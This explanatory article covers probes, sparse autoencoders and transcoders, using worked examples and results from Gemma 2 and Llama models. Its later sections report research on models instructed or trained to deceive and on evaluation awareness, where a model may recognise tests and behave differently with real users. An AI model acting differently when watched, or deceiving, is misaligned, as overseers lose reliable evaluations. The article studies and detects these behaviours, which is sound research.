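# Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders: three ways of finding interpretable structure in neural networks

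## Activations, concepts and three kinds of question

Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools for interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. The activations contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but no person chose what any of the numbers should stand for. Nor does the model contain a list of facts or rules that an engineer could read instead. The three tools search activations for concepts, meaning properties that a person can name, such as "this text is French" or "this statement is false".

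### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind that interpretability researchers use a great deal. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 256,128. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector of 2,304 numbers, and the model starts processing a token from that vector. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's technical report, gives these sizes and puts the number of layers, or blocks, at 26.

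Each block computes two vectors and adds them to the one already there. In simplified form, if rᵢ is a token's vector after block i, then

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ comes from the block's attention layer and mᵢ from its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from it and adds a result back, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

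The attention layer moves information between tokens. In Gemma 2 2B it has eight heads that work in parallel. Each takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. Without attention, the vector at the last word of the prompt, "in", could not contain any information about Dallas.

The MLP layer processes one token position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function φ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. In the notation of *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the output is W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out. The neurons are the individual entries of φ(W_in x + b_in). Gemma 2 uses a gated variant in which each neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its value is φ(g·x) × (u·x). In both designs, the layer multiplies each neuron's value by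 a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *gemma-2-2b / config.json*, lists 9,216 neurons per MLP layer, four times the width of the residual stream. (The technical report lists 18,432, apparently because that figure includes both halves of the gated layer.) The model's 26 layers have 239,616 of these neurons in total. By the halfway point, 13 layers of neurons have added their outputs to the residual stream, which has only 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 52 neurons.

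After the last block, the model scores each vocabulary entry by comparing the entry's vector with the final vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. On this prompt, "Austin" should have the highest probability.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The neuron was the natural place to start looking for concepts. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neuron activations would change the computation. This gives some reason to hope that one neuron stands for one concept. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no such special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

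Some neurons respond to a single recognizable concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found units that respond to curves, dog heads and other easily named things. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, which showed that it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make connections as well as individual units hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

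Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a larger study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent, had explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. Some of the failure may be due to the explanations being short, but the figure matched what people saw when they examined neurons by hand.

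The proposed cause was superposition. A network may have more concepts to store than dimensions, and it can fit them in by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of concept values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs them approximately as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five concepts and two dimensions, the outcome depends on how often the concepts occur. If all five are usually present, the trained network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If each is rare, the network stores more than two, in overlapping directions.

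Rarity matters because concepts stored in the same few dimensions can be misread when they occur together. For example, five concepts can be assigned directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present, it registers at 1, its two neighbours at cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the two on the far side at −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two concepts 144 degrees apart occur together, each cancels most of the other. After the same bias and ReLU, both read zero, while the absent concept between them reads 0.31. Researchers call this kind of error interference. If concepts seldom occur together, these errors are rare, and the network does better overall by storing all five.

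If real networks do the same, most neurons will overlap with several concept directions, so we should expect them to be polysemantic. This was an extrapolation from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues gave an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

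Some researchers now think the field overestimated superposition, and neurons have regained some credibility as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons account almost entirely for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs on a standard test. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found neurons about as readable as transcoder units when they looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, but clearly less readable over the full range. Still, researchers began looking for other units because they believed neurons were unreadable, and most of today's tools came from that search.

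### Three questions about the same activations

A researcher might suspect that the model, given the Dallas prompt, works out the state before the capital. The researcher could ask three different questions about this.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labeled activations to detect whether one chosen concept, such as "Texas", is present at a given layer and token. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation and a weight vector w to produce a score, which is high when the concept is present and low when it is not.

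Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to ask which concepts are present in an activation, including ones nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit, or latent, has its own direction in activation space, and a person works out afterwards what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

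Transcoders help researchers study how a model computes one concept from others. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, usually for an MLP layer. Because only a few of its latents are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can trace which latents feed into which as the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Many papers use "feature" both for the unit that an SAE has learned and for whatever the model itself represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, calls the learned unit a "latent" to keep the two apart. Using one word for both makes it easy to assume, without evidence, that a learned unit matches something in the model. The collection has SAEs for three places in a block: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer,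 and the residual stream after both. An SAE describes the activation at one such place, while a transcoder describes how the MLP layer turns its input into its output.

In an overview by researchers from several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues sort the methods by whether they test a hypothesis or generate one. A researcher needs a hypothesis before training a probe. With SAEs and transcoders, a researcher can find hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but then has to test them by other means. On the Dallas prompt, tracing through transcoders showed that latents for Texas became active in Gemma 2 2B, followed by latents that promote the answer "Austin". It also showed shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. A probe for "Texas" could have confirmed a suspected intermediate step, but it would not have revealed the shortcuts.

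### Present is not the same as used

Even if the probe for "Texas" works perfectly, the model might still produce "Austin" entirely by the shortcut, with Texas represented in the activations only as a by-product. Testing this requires changing the activation and seeing whether the answer changes. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention, and there are three common kinds.

In ablation, the researcher removes a neuron or latent by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, or removes a direction by subtracting it from the activation. The average is often safer than zero, because the unit may hardly ever be zero, and the model's response to an unusual value is weak evidence of how it normally works. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction, often one found by a probe, to see whether the output shifts towards the concept. In swapping, or activation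 patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the activation from the first run into the second. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied part carries information that the model uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both swapping and probes on a 12-layer image transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. They took a picture with two shapes and a copy with one of them erased, leaving the other shape unchanged. When they copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such activations. In the last layers, probes read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the answer. So a probe can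 miss information that drives the answer and find information that no longer affects it. The study covered only one small model on artificial pictures, but the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activation into SAE latents and ranked the latents in two ways, by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 in each ranking had 12 latents in common. They then ablated latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing latents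 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, though it changed the probe's score far more. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". The latents therefore affect the answer, but removing them did not make the model honest.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic data to show that a property can be easy to read from a model's representation even when the task never required it. This is the usual argument for intervening, but the paper also warns that interventions can be hard to interpret. If a model performs just as well with the information suppressed, it did not need that information, but if it performs worse, the property may have mattered or the suppression may have damaged something else. An intervention on "Texas" is informative to the extent that it removes all the information about Texas and little else.

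### What a good test needs

A claim about a model's internals should imply a prediction that could turn out wrong. Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors is a good example. If a neuron detects curves at one angle, rotating the picture should make it stop activating and make the neuron for the next angle activate, and they observed this. Images that excite a neuron are weaker evidence, because a person looking at a few of them will usually find something they have in common.

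High scores can mislead in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a single neuron that detects each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The best neuron for each phrase distinguished texts containing the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance. If a neuron really detects a phrase, its strongest activations in ordinary text should also occur on that phrase. This was true of almost none of these neurons, compared with about 76 per cent of the transcoder latents that the same procedure selected.

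The second requirement is a baseline. A flip rate of 13 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing that removing the same number of random latents flips 1 per cent. Huang and Chang trained their probes on empty background patches as well as on the shapes. In the final layers, the probes could recover the count from the background too, so high accuracy in those layers was not specific to the shapes. Probes can also be checked by training the same classifier on random labels, which shows how much it can memorise.

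Finally, the data that produced a hypothesis cannot also confirm it, because with thousands of latents to choose from, some will match any pattern by luck. Arora and colleagues selected their neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and measured the effect on 40 others. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their ablation, choosing the latents on one half of the statements and testing them on the other. Ablating the latents on both lists flipped 12 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-only latents and 1 per cent for random ones. The order is the same as before, but the lead over the probe-only latents is under four points, much smaller than the headline comparison of 27 per cent with 6 suggests.

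## What each method assumes about how concepts are stored

Removing a concept from an activation, as Tiwari and colleagues tried to do with truth, makes sense only if the activation is a sum of separate contributions, so that one can come out and leave the others intact. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, it is

y = Wz

Here y is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The list z has one entry for each of the m concepts the model can store. Each entry is the strength of that concept in the text, or zero if it is absent. Each column of the matrix W is one concept's direction. If a text is mostly about Dallas and slightly humorous, its activation is a large multiple of the Dallas direction plus a small multiple of the humour direction. The hypothesis usually includes a sparsity assumption, which is that at most k concepts are present in any one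 text, where k is far smaller than m.

The equation describes how concepts are stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes this from a stronger claim about how they can be read, called linear accessibility. A concept is linearly accessible if there is a fixed vector b for which b·y is within a small error ε of the concept's strength on every text in a given set. Researchers have often treated the two claims as one, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that the storage claim implies linear accessibility.

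That is normally true when there are no more concepts than dimensions, because one can undo W. With more concepts than dimensions, W has no inverse, and reading concept i with a vector bᵢ gives zᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) plus interference of zⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ) from every other concept j in the text. The reading is accurate if bᵢ·wᵢ is close to 1 and the total interference is small.

Here, bᵢ need not equal wᵢ. If "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the first direction is 1 and with the second is 0. Garg and colleagues prove that a concept's reading vector can be almost perpendicular to its storage direction, although the two must nearly coincide if all the vectors have length close to 1. So the vector a probe learns for a concept is not always the right one to add when steering.

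### What each tool adds

A linear probe assumes the least of the three methods. It only requires that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separate the activations that contain its one concept from those that don't. Other concepts don't have to be sparse or additive, or even have directions. But the boundary only has to exist for the texts in the training and test sets, so a good score doesn't show whether it holds for other texts.

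Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover both W and z from activations alone. Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs three assumptions to narrow the choice: few concepts are active at once, their contributions add, and each concept has a single direction along which only its strength varies. The usual encoder, the half of the SAE that estimates concept strengths, adds another assumption. It computes each latent from one weighted sum and a threshold, so it works best when concepts are linearly accessible.

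If the assumptions hold, the dictionary is close to unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* for the case in which every combination of K concepts occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. In that case, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents, and any dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once. They give the example of a person who has always seen trees beside sidewalks and coins one word for the pair. One word is shorter than two, but when the person sees a tree alone, they have to describe it as "the pair, minus the sidewalk", so separate words would have been better.

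A transcoder makes the SAE's assumptions about the layer's input and output, and also assumes that the layer's computation on each token splits into a few simple steps. Each step takes one weighted sum of the input, applies a threshold and adds a multiple of one vector to the output. The neurons of an MLP layer already work roughly this way, so the added assumption is mainly that a handful of latents can do what thousands of neurons do together. If the layer computes a smooth function of several dimensions at once, such as a rotation, the transcoder may need many latents, each accurate over a small range.

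### Three concepts in two dimensions

The gap between storing and reading appears with as few as three concepts. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, at most two concepts occur together, and each has a strength between 0 and 1. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A text with concept 1 at strength 0.3 and concept 2 at strength 1 has the activation 0.3w₁ + w₂ = (−0.2, 0.866).

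No line can separate all the texts that contain concept 1 from all those that do not. The text above contains concept 1 and has activation (−0.2, 0.866). Replacing concept 2 with concept 3 gives another text that contains concept 1, with activation (−0.2, −0.866). Any line with both of these points on its "present" side also has their midpoint, (−0.2, 0), on that side. But a text with concepts 2 and 3 at strength 0.2 each, and no concept 1, has exactly that activation. No amount of training data will therefore produce a probe that classifies all three texts correctly.

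Yet the activation still determines the answer if we look for the fewest concepts that can produce (−0.2, 0.866) with non-negative strengths. One concept is not enough, because the point lies along none of the three directions. With concepts 1 and 2, the second coordinate gives z₂ = 1, and the first then gives z₁ = −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Concepts 1 and 3 would require z₃ = −1, and concepts 2 and 3 would require z₃ = −0.3, but negative strengths are not allowed. Concepts 1 and 2 therefore give the sparsest code, which is also the true one.

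Other codes for the same activation use all three concepts. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same positive amount t to every strength leaves the activation unchanged. But it raises the total strength from 1.3 to 1.3 + 3t, so in this example the sparsest code also has the smallest total strength. This matters for larger problems because nobody can search every combination of thousands of concepts, but computers can minimise a total quickly. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, gives conditions under which the code with the smallest total is also the sparsest.

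An SAE latent with a ReLU is no better than the line, because it computes ReLU(v·y + c), which is positive only on the side of a line where v·y is greater than −c. For the text above, w₁·y is −0.2, so a latent that reads along w₁ with no bias gives zero even though concept 1 is present. The correct strength of concept 1 is ReLU(y₁ + |y₂|/√3), and no single weighted sum can compute the absolute value. Two latents can represent the concept together, since the larger of ReLU(y₁ + y₂/√3) and ReLU(y₁ − y₂/√3) always equals the correct strength. A researcher reading such a dictionary would find two latents for one concept.

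A probe can fail here even when it is perfect on the training texts, so the failure is easy to overlook. Suppose the training texts pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The line through the origin along w₂ then separates the training texts perfectly, because concepts 1 and 3 move the activation to opposite sides of it. On a text with both, the probe detects concept 1 only if it is stronger than concept 3, so with random strengths it misses half the cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for a close variant, in which w₁ is twice as long and the probe must detect whether concept 1 exceeds one half. By this formula, at 120 degrees, a probe that is perfect on the training pairs is 75 per cent accurate on the new pair. All the errors are misses, which are worse than false alarms if concept 1 is something dangerous.

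### How many dimensions reading takes

Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they also store far more concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear method to recover the concepts, and about 20,000 for a linear one. With m concepts in total and k active, the first figure is k ln(m/k), or 100 × ln 10,000. The second comes from the lower bound that Garg and colleagues proved for linear methods, (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k). Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show only the order of magnitude. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the first formula, which would be 1,840 dimensions here. By these estimates, Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would be enough for a nonlinear method but far too few for a linear one.

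The k² comes from the worst case. If 100 active concepts all leak into a reading with the same sign, each leak must stay below a hundredth of the tolerated error. The number of dimensions needed to fit a million directions with so little overlap grows with the inverse square of the overlap allowed. Garg and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the probe adds a bias and any steadily increasing function, such as a sigmoid, because the output still rises and falls with a single weighted sum.

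In an ordinary text, some leaks are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to read every concept with high probability. For a million concepts with 100 active, a tolerated error of one half and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues, with the same tolerance and its own constants included, takes about 2.6 million. With 10 active concepts, Vompa's figure drops to about 1,530, which would fit in Gemma 2 2B.

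So a probe may work on almost every text and still fail on particular combinations of concepts. Nobody knows how often this happens in language models, because m and k are unknown for all of them and learned directions are not random. There is some reason to expect models to keep important concepts linearly accessible, since the neurons in the next layer also start from weighted sums. But a model has many layers, and Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out nonlinear recovery step by step, in which case a model could use concepts that no linear probe can read.

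### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the tools on artificial data that satisfies y = Wz exactly. Concept 1 occurred only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the test data. The task was to predict whether the value of concept 1 was above one half.

For comparison, they gave the true W to FISTA, a standard algorithm that searches for a sparse code separately for each activation, usually over a hundred or more steps. It was correct about 97 per cent of the time at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the new combinations were readable in principle. When FISTA had to learn its own dictionary, it still reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 for a linear probe. With more concepts, it increasingly failed to learn the right directions and fell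 behind the probe. Classifiers trained on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over those trained on the raw activations at any size.

More training data helped FISTA with a learned dictionary much more than it helped the SAEs. The researchers tested the methods on 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. They scored each method by how well its codes correlated with the true strengths of the concepts, where 1 is perfect. FISTA with a learned dictionary rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two common types of SAE levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and a third got worse.

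Different versions of the paper give different explanations. In the August 2026 conference version, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder, which makes its estimate in a single pass instead of searching. They write that searching at test time substantially improves results on new combinations, even with the SAE's own dictionary. In a revision dated 7 October 2026, they blame the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the ICML 2026 listing also gives the dictionary as the cause.

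The October version has the more direct evidence. When FISTA replaced an SAE's encoder but used the SAE's dictionary, the correlation with the true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. In another test, on the three-concept problem, an SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it still assigned every example of the new combination to one from training.

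The encoder also contributes to the errors. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active, an SAE with ReLU latents switched on about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. Tuning the replacement search raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs at that size, and one appendix of the October version still describes the encoder as the bottleneck. Even so, the dictionary was not wrong in every case, since a Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, learned nearly correct dictionary directions when there were only 100 concepts. On balance, both the encoder and the dictionary fail, and the dictionary limits how much a better encoder can help.

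Experiments on real activations cannot settle the question, because the true dictionary is unknown. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The rise was 0.100 with an ordinary Top-K SAE, 0.041 with an encoder that repeatedly picks the best-matching latent and subtracts its contribution, and 0.132 with a different iterative encoder that uses 16 steps. Each SAE learned its dictionary together with its encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

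On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a classifier on FISTA codes averaged 95.8 per cent, one on raw activations 95.6 and one on Top-K SAE latents 94.6. The methods rank in the same order as on the artificial data, but the gaps are small, and these tasks do not withhold any combination of concepts from training. No public benchmark for natural text does, so the failure on new combinations has not been tested in language models.

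### Concepts that are not single directions

Days of the week do not fit the description used so far, in which each concept has one direction and only its strength varies. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for representations that occupy several dimensions and cannot be split into separate one-dimensional concepts. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the seven days arranged in order around one circle and the twelve months around another. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. Adding two days, for example, is a turn of about 103 degrees around the circle of days, whatever the starting day.

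The points between two days on the circle might also mean something, such as late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since mentioning an early hour moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and a late hour moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle at constant speed at layer 2, the model's later activations and output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother when they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, which may explain why earlier work had found a smooth response.

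They reproduced the shifts with time of day, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The decisive test was an intervention on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, which they had found by comparing late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore stores the time of day outside the weekday circle.

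The gaps between days don't represent uncertainty either. When the prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved 21 to 27 per cent nearer to the centre. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because of the preceding words, which shifted all seven days by nearly the same amount. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained. This is what y = Wz predicts if the day and its context contribute separately. Weekdays are discrete, though, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

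For many purposes, then, the tools still work when concepts are arranged in a circle. A line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a probe for "Monday" works. Vompa defends the linear hypothesis on the same grounds, arguing that each day is linearly separable even though the set of weekdays may need two dimensions. An SAE can likewise give each day its own latent.

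A list of seven weekday latents loses their arrangement: it does not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, unless someone compares the latents' directions. The loss is greater with transcoders, because the arrangement may be part of how the model calculates. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition. There is evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. But when researchers traced addition through transcoders, they found no helix, only latents that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. A transcoder's outputs may match the model's on every prompt even if its description of the method is wrong. It might similarly describe weekday arithmetic as up to 49 separate facts instead of one rotation.

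### Which hypotheses each tool could refute

If a probe succeeds on new data and beats the baselines, the layer holds linearly readable information about the concept. If it fails despite plenty of labels, that is evidence that the concept is not linearly readable at that layer. The layer may still store the concept, as in the three-concept example, where the concept is present even though no probe can detect it perfectly. Testing whether a probe detects the concept itself, rather than something that usually accompanies it, requires a test set with combinations of the two that were missing from the training set.

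An SAE's failure to find a concept is harder to interpret. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' SAEs failed on data for which the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction, so a missing latent doesn't refute the hypothesis or show that the model lacks the concept. Peng and colleagues test the hypothesis by comparing SAEs with each other. They prove that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse concepts, a small SAE with suitable sparsity should recover the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different texts should also agree on the concepts that are common in both.

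This was tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the latents in an SAE of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of latents matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that also finds directions without labels, the match rate was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. As the theory predicts, some broad concepts disappeared as the SAEs grew and narrower latents replaced them, then returned at larger sizes.

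Much lower figures would have been strong evidence against a fixed set of concepts. The reported figures are good evidence that SAEs find something stable, but weaker evidence that each stable latent is a separate concept with its own direction. SAEs of every size could also learn the same seven latents from seven tight clusters on a circle.

A researcher can use a transcoder to test a claim about how a model reaches an answer. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin would refute the claim that the model relies only on Texas for that prompt, if intervening on the shortcut changes the answer. A single trace can't test a claim about a general method, because it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. A list of lookup-table latents wouldn't refute the helix either, because a transcoder can produce such a list whether or not the helix exists. To test the helix, a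 researcher would have to train probes for position along it, move activations from one position to another, and check whether the model's sums change by the right amount.

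## Training a linear probe and testing what it found

A language model may detect when someone is testing it, in which case its behaviour in safety tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour with ordinary users. Asking the model doesn't help much, because the question itself suggests a test. Several groups have therefore trained linear probes to look in the model's activations for a distinction between tests and ordinary use. Most of the work is in finding out what these probes have learned, since training them is easy.

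### From a hypothesis to labelled activations

The hypothesis should define the concept well enough that someone could label examples without seeing the probe's scores. This is hard for a concept such as lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. By that definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because the training may have changed what it believes. The paper surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe that scores such a model as honest may therefore be correct, even if the example is labelled a lie.

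The researcher then collects examples with and without the concept that are otherwise as similar as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) paired a question about being tested with the answer "(A) Yes" in one copy and "(B) No" in the other. The paper balanced the two letters across the training data because the probe could otherwise have learned to tell A from B.

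Pairs like these are tidy, but they are unlike the prompts people send in practice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) instead used natural text, comparing questions from three standard benchmarks with the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark questions were about twice as long, so Devbunova selected chatbot messages to match their lengths. Natural text is closer to what the probe will be used on, but the two sets differ in more ways that need to be controlled for.

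Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so researchers usually train a probe at many layers and compare them. Nguyen and colleagues did this at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They went on to use the probe from layer 23, which had an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They chose the layer using the same questions they report this score on, so the score is slightly optimistic. Cooney and colleagues avoided this by tuning their probes on a separate set of questions and prompts.

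The choice of token matters as much. Researchers usually probe the last token of a prompt, because attention can gather information from the whole prompt there. But in one of Heidari and colleagues' six models, Nemotron 49B, the probe worked at the last token only in the earliest layers and was close to chance after that. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the probe also separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers. To detect lying, researchers often add a question such as "Did you lie?" and read the activation where the model answers, so the probe reads the same kind of token in every conversation.

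### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression turns an activation x into a probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training chooses the weights w and the bias b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second, the regularisation term, penalises large weights.

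The simpler alternative is the difference of means:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The score is then v·x. The method has nothing to tune and works with a handful of examples, which is why Heidari and colleagues could use 16 pairs.

The two methods can give different directions even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the happy part cancels in the difference of means, leaving (1, 0), the "cat" direction. This direction is an imperfect detector, because a text with no cat and a happiness of 2 scores 1.2, while a neutral text about a cat scores 1. Logistic regression can instead learn a multiple of the reading vector (1, −0.75), which ignores happiness. The difference of means is therefore the more natural choice for steering,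 and logistic regression is the more natural choice for detection if there are enough examples to estimate the correction.

Regularisation matters because activations have so many dimensions. Devbunova had 1,076 prompts of each kind, and activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training examples isn't evidence that the probe has learned a pattern. Researchers can check whether it has by testing it on held-out examples from the same source. To check whether the pattern is the intended one, they need examples from a different source, in which the other differences between the two classes have changed or disappeared.

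### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A classifier with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any detailed description of the input, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model organises the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

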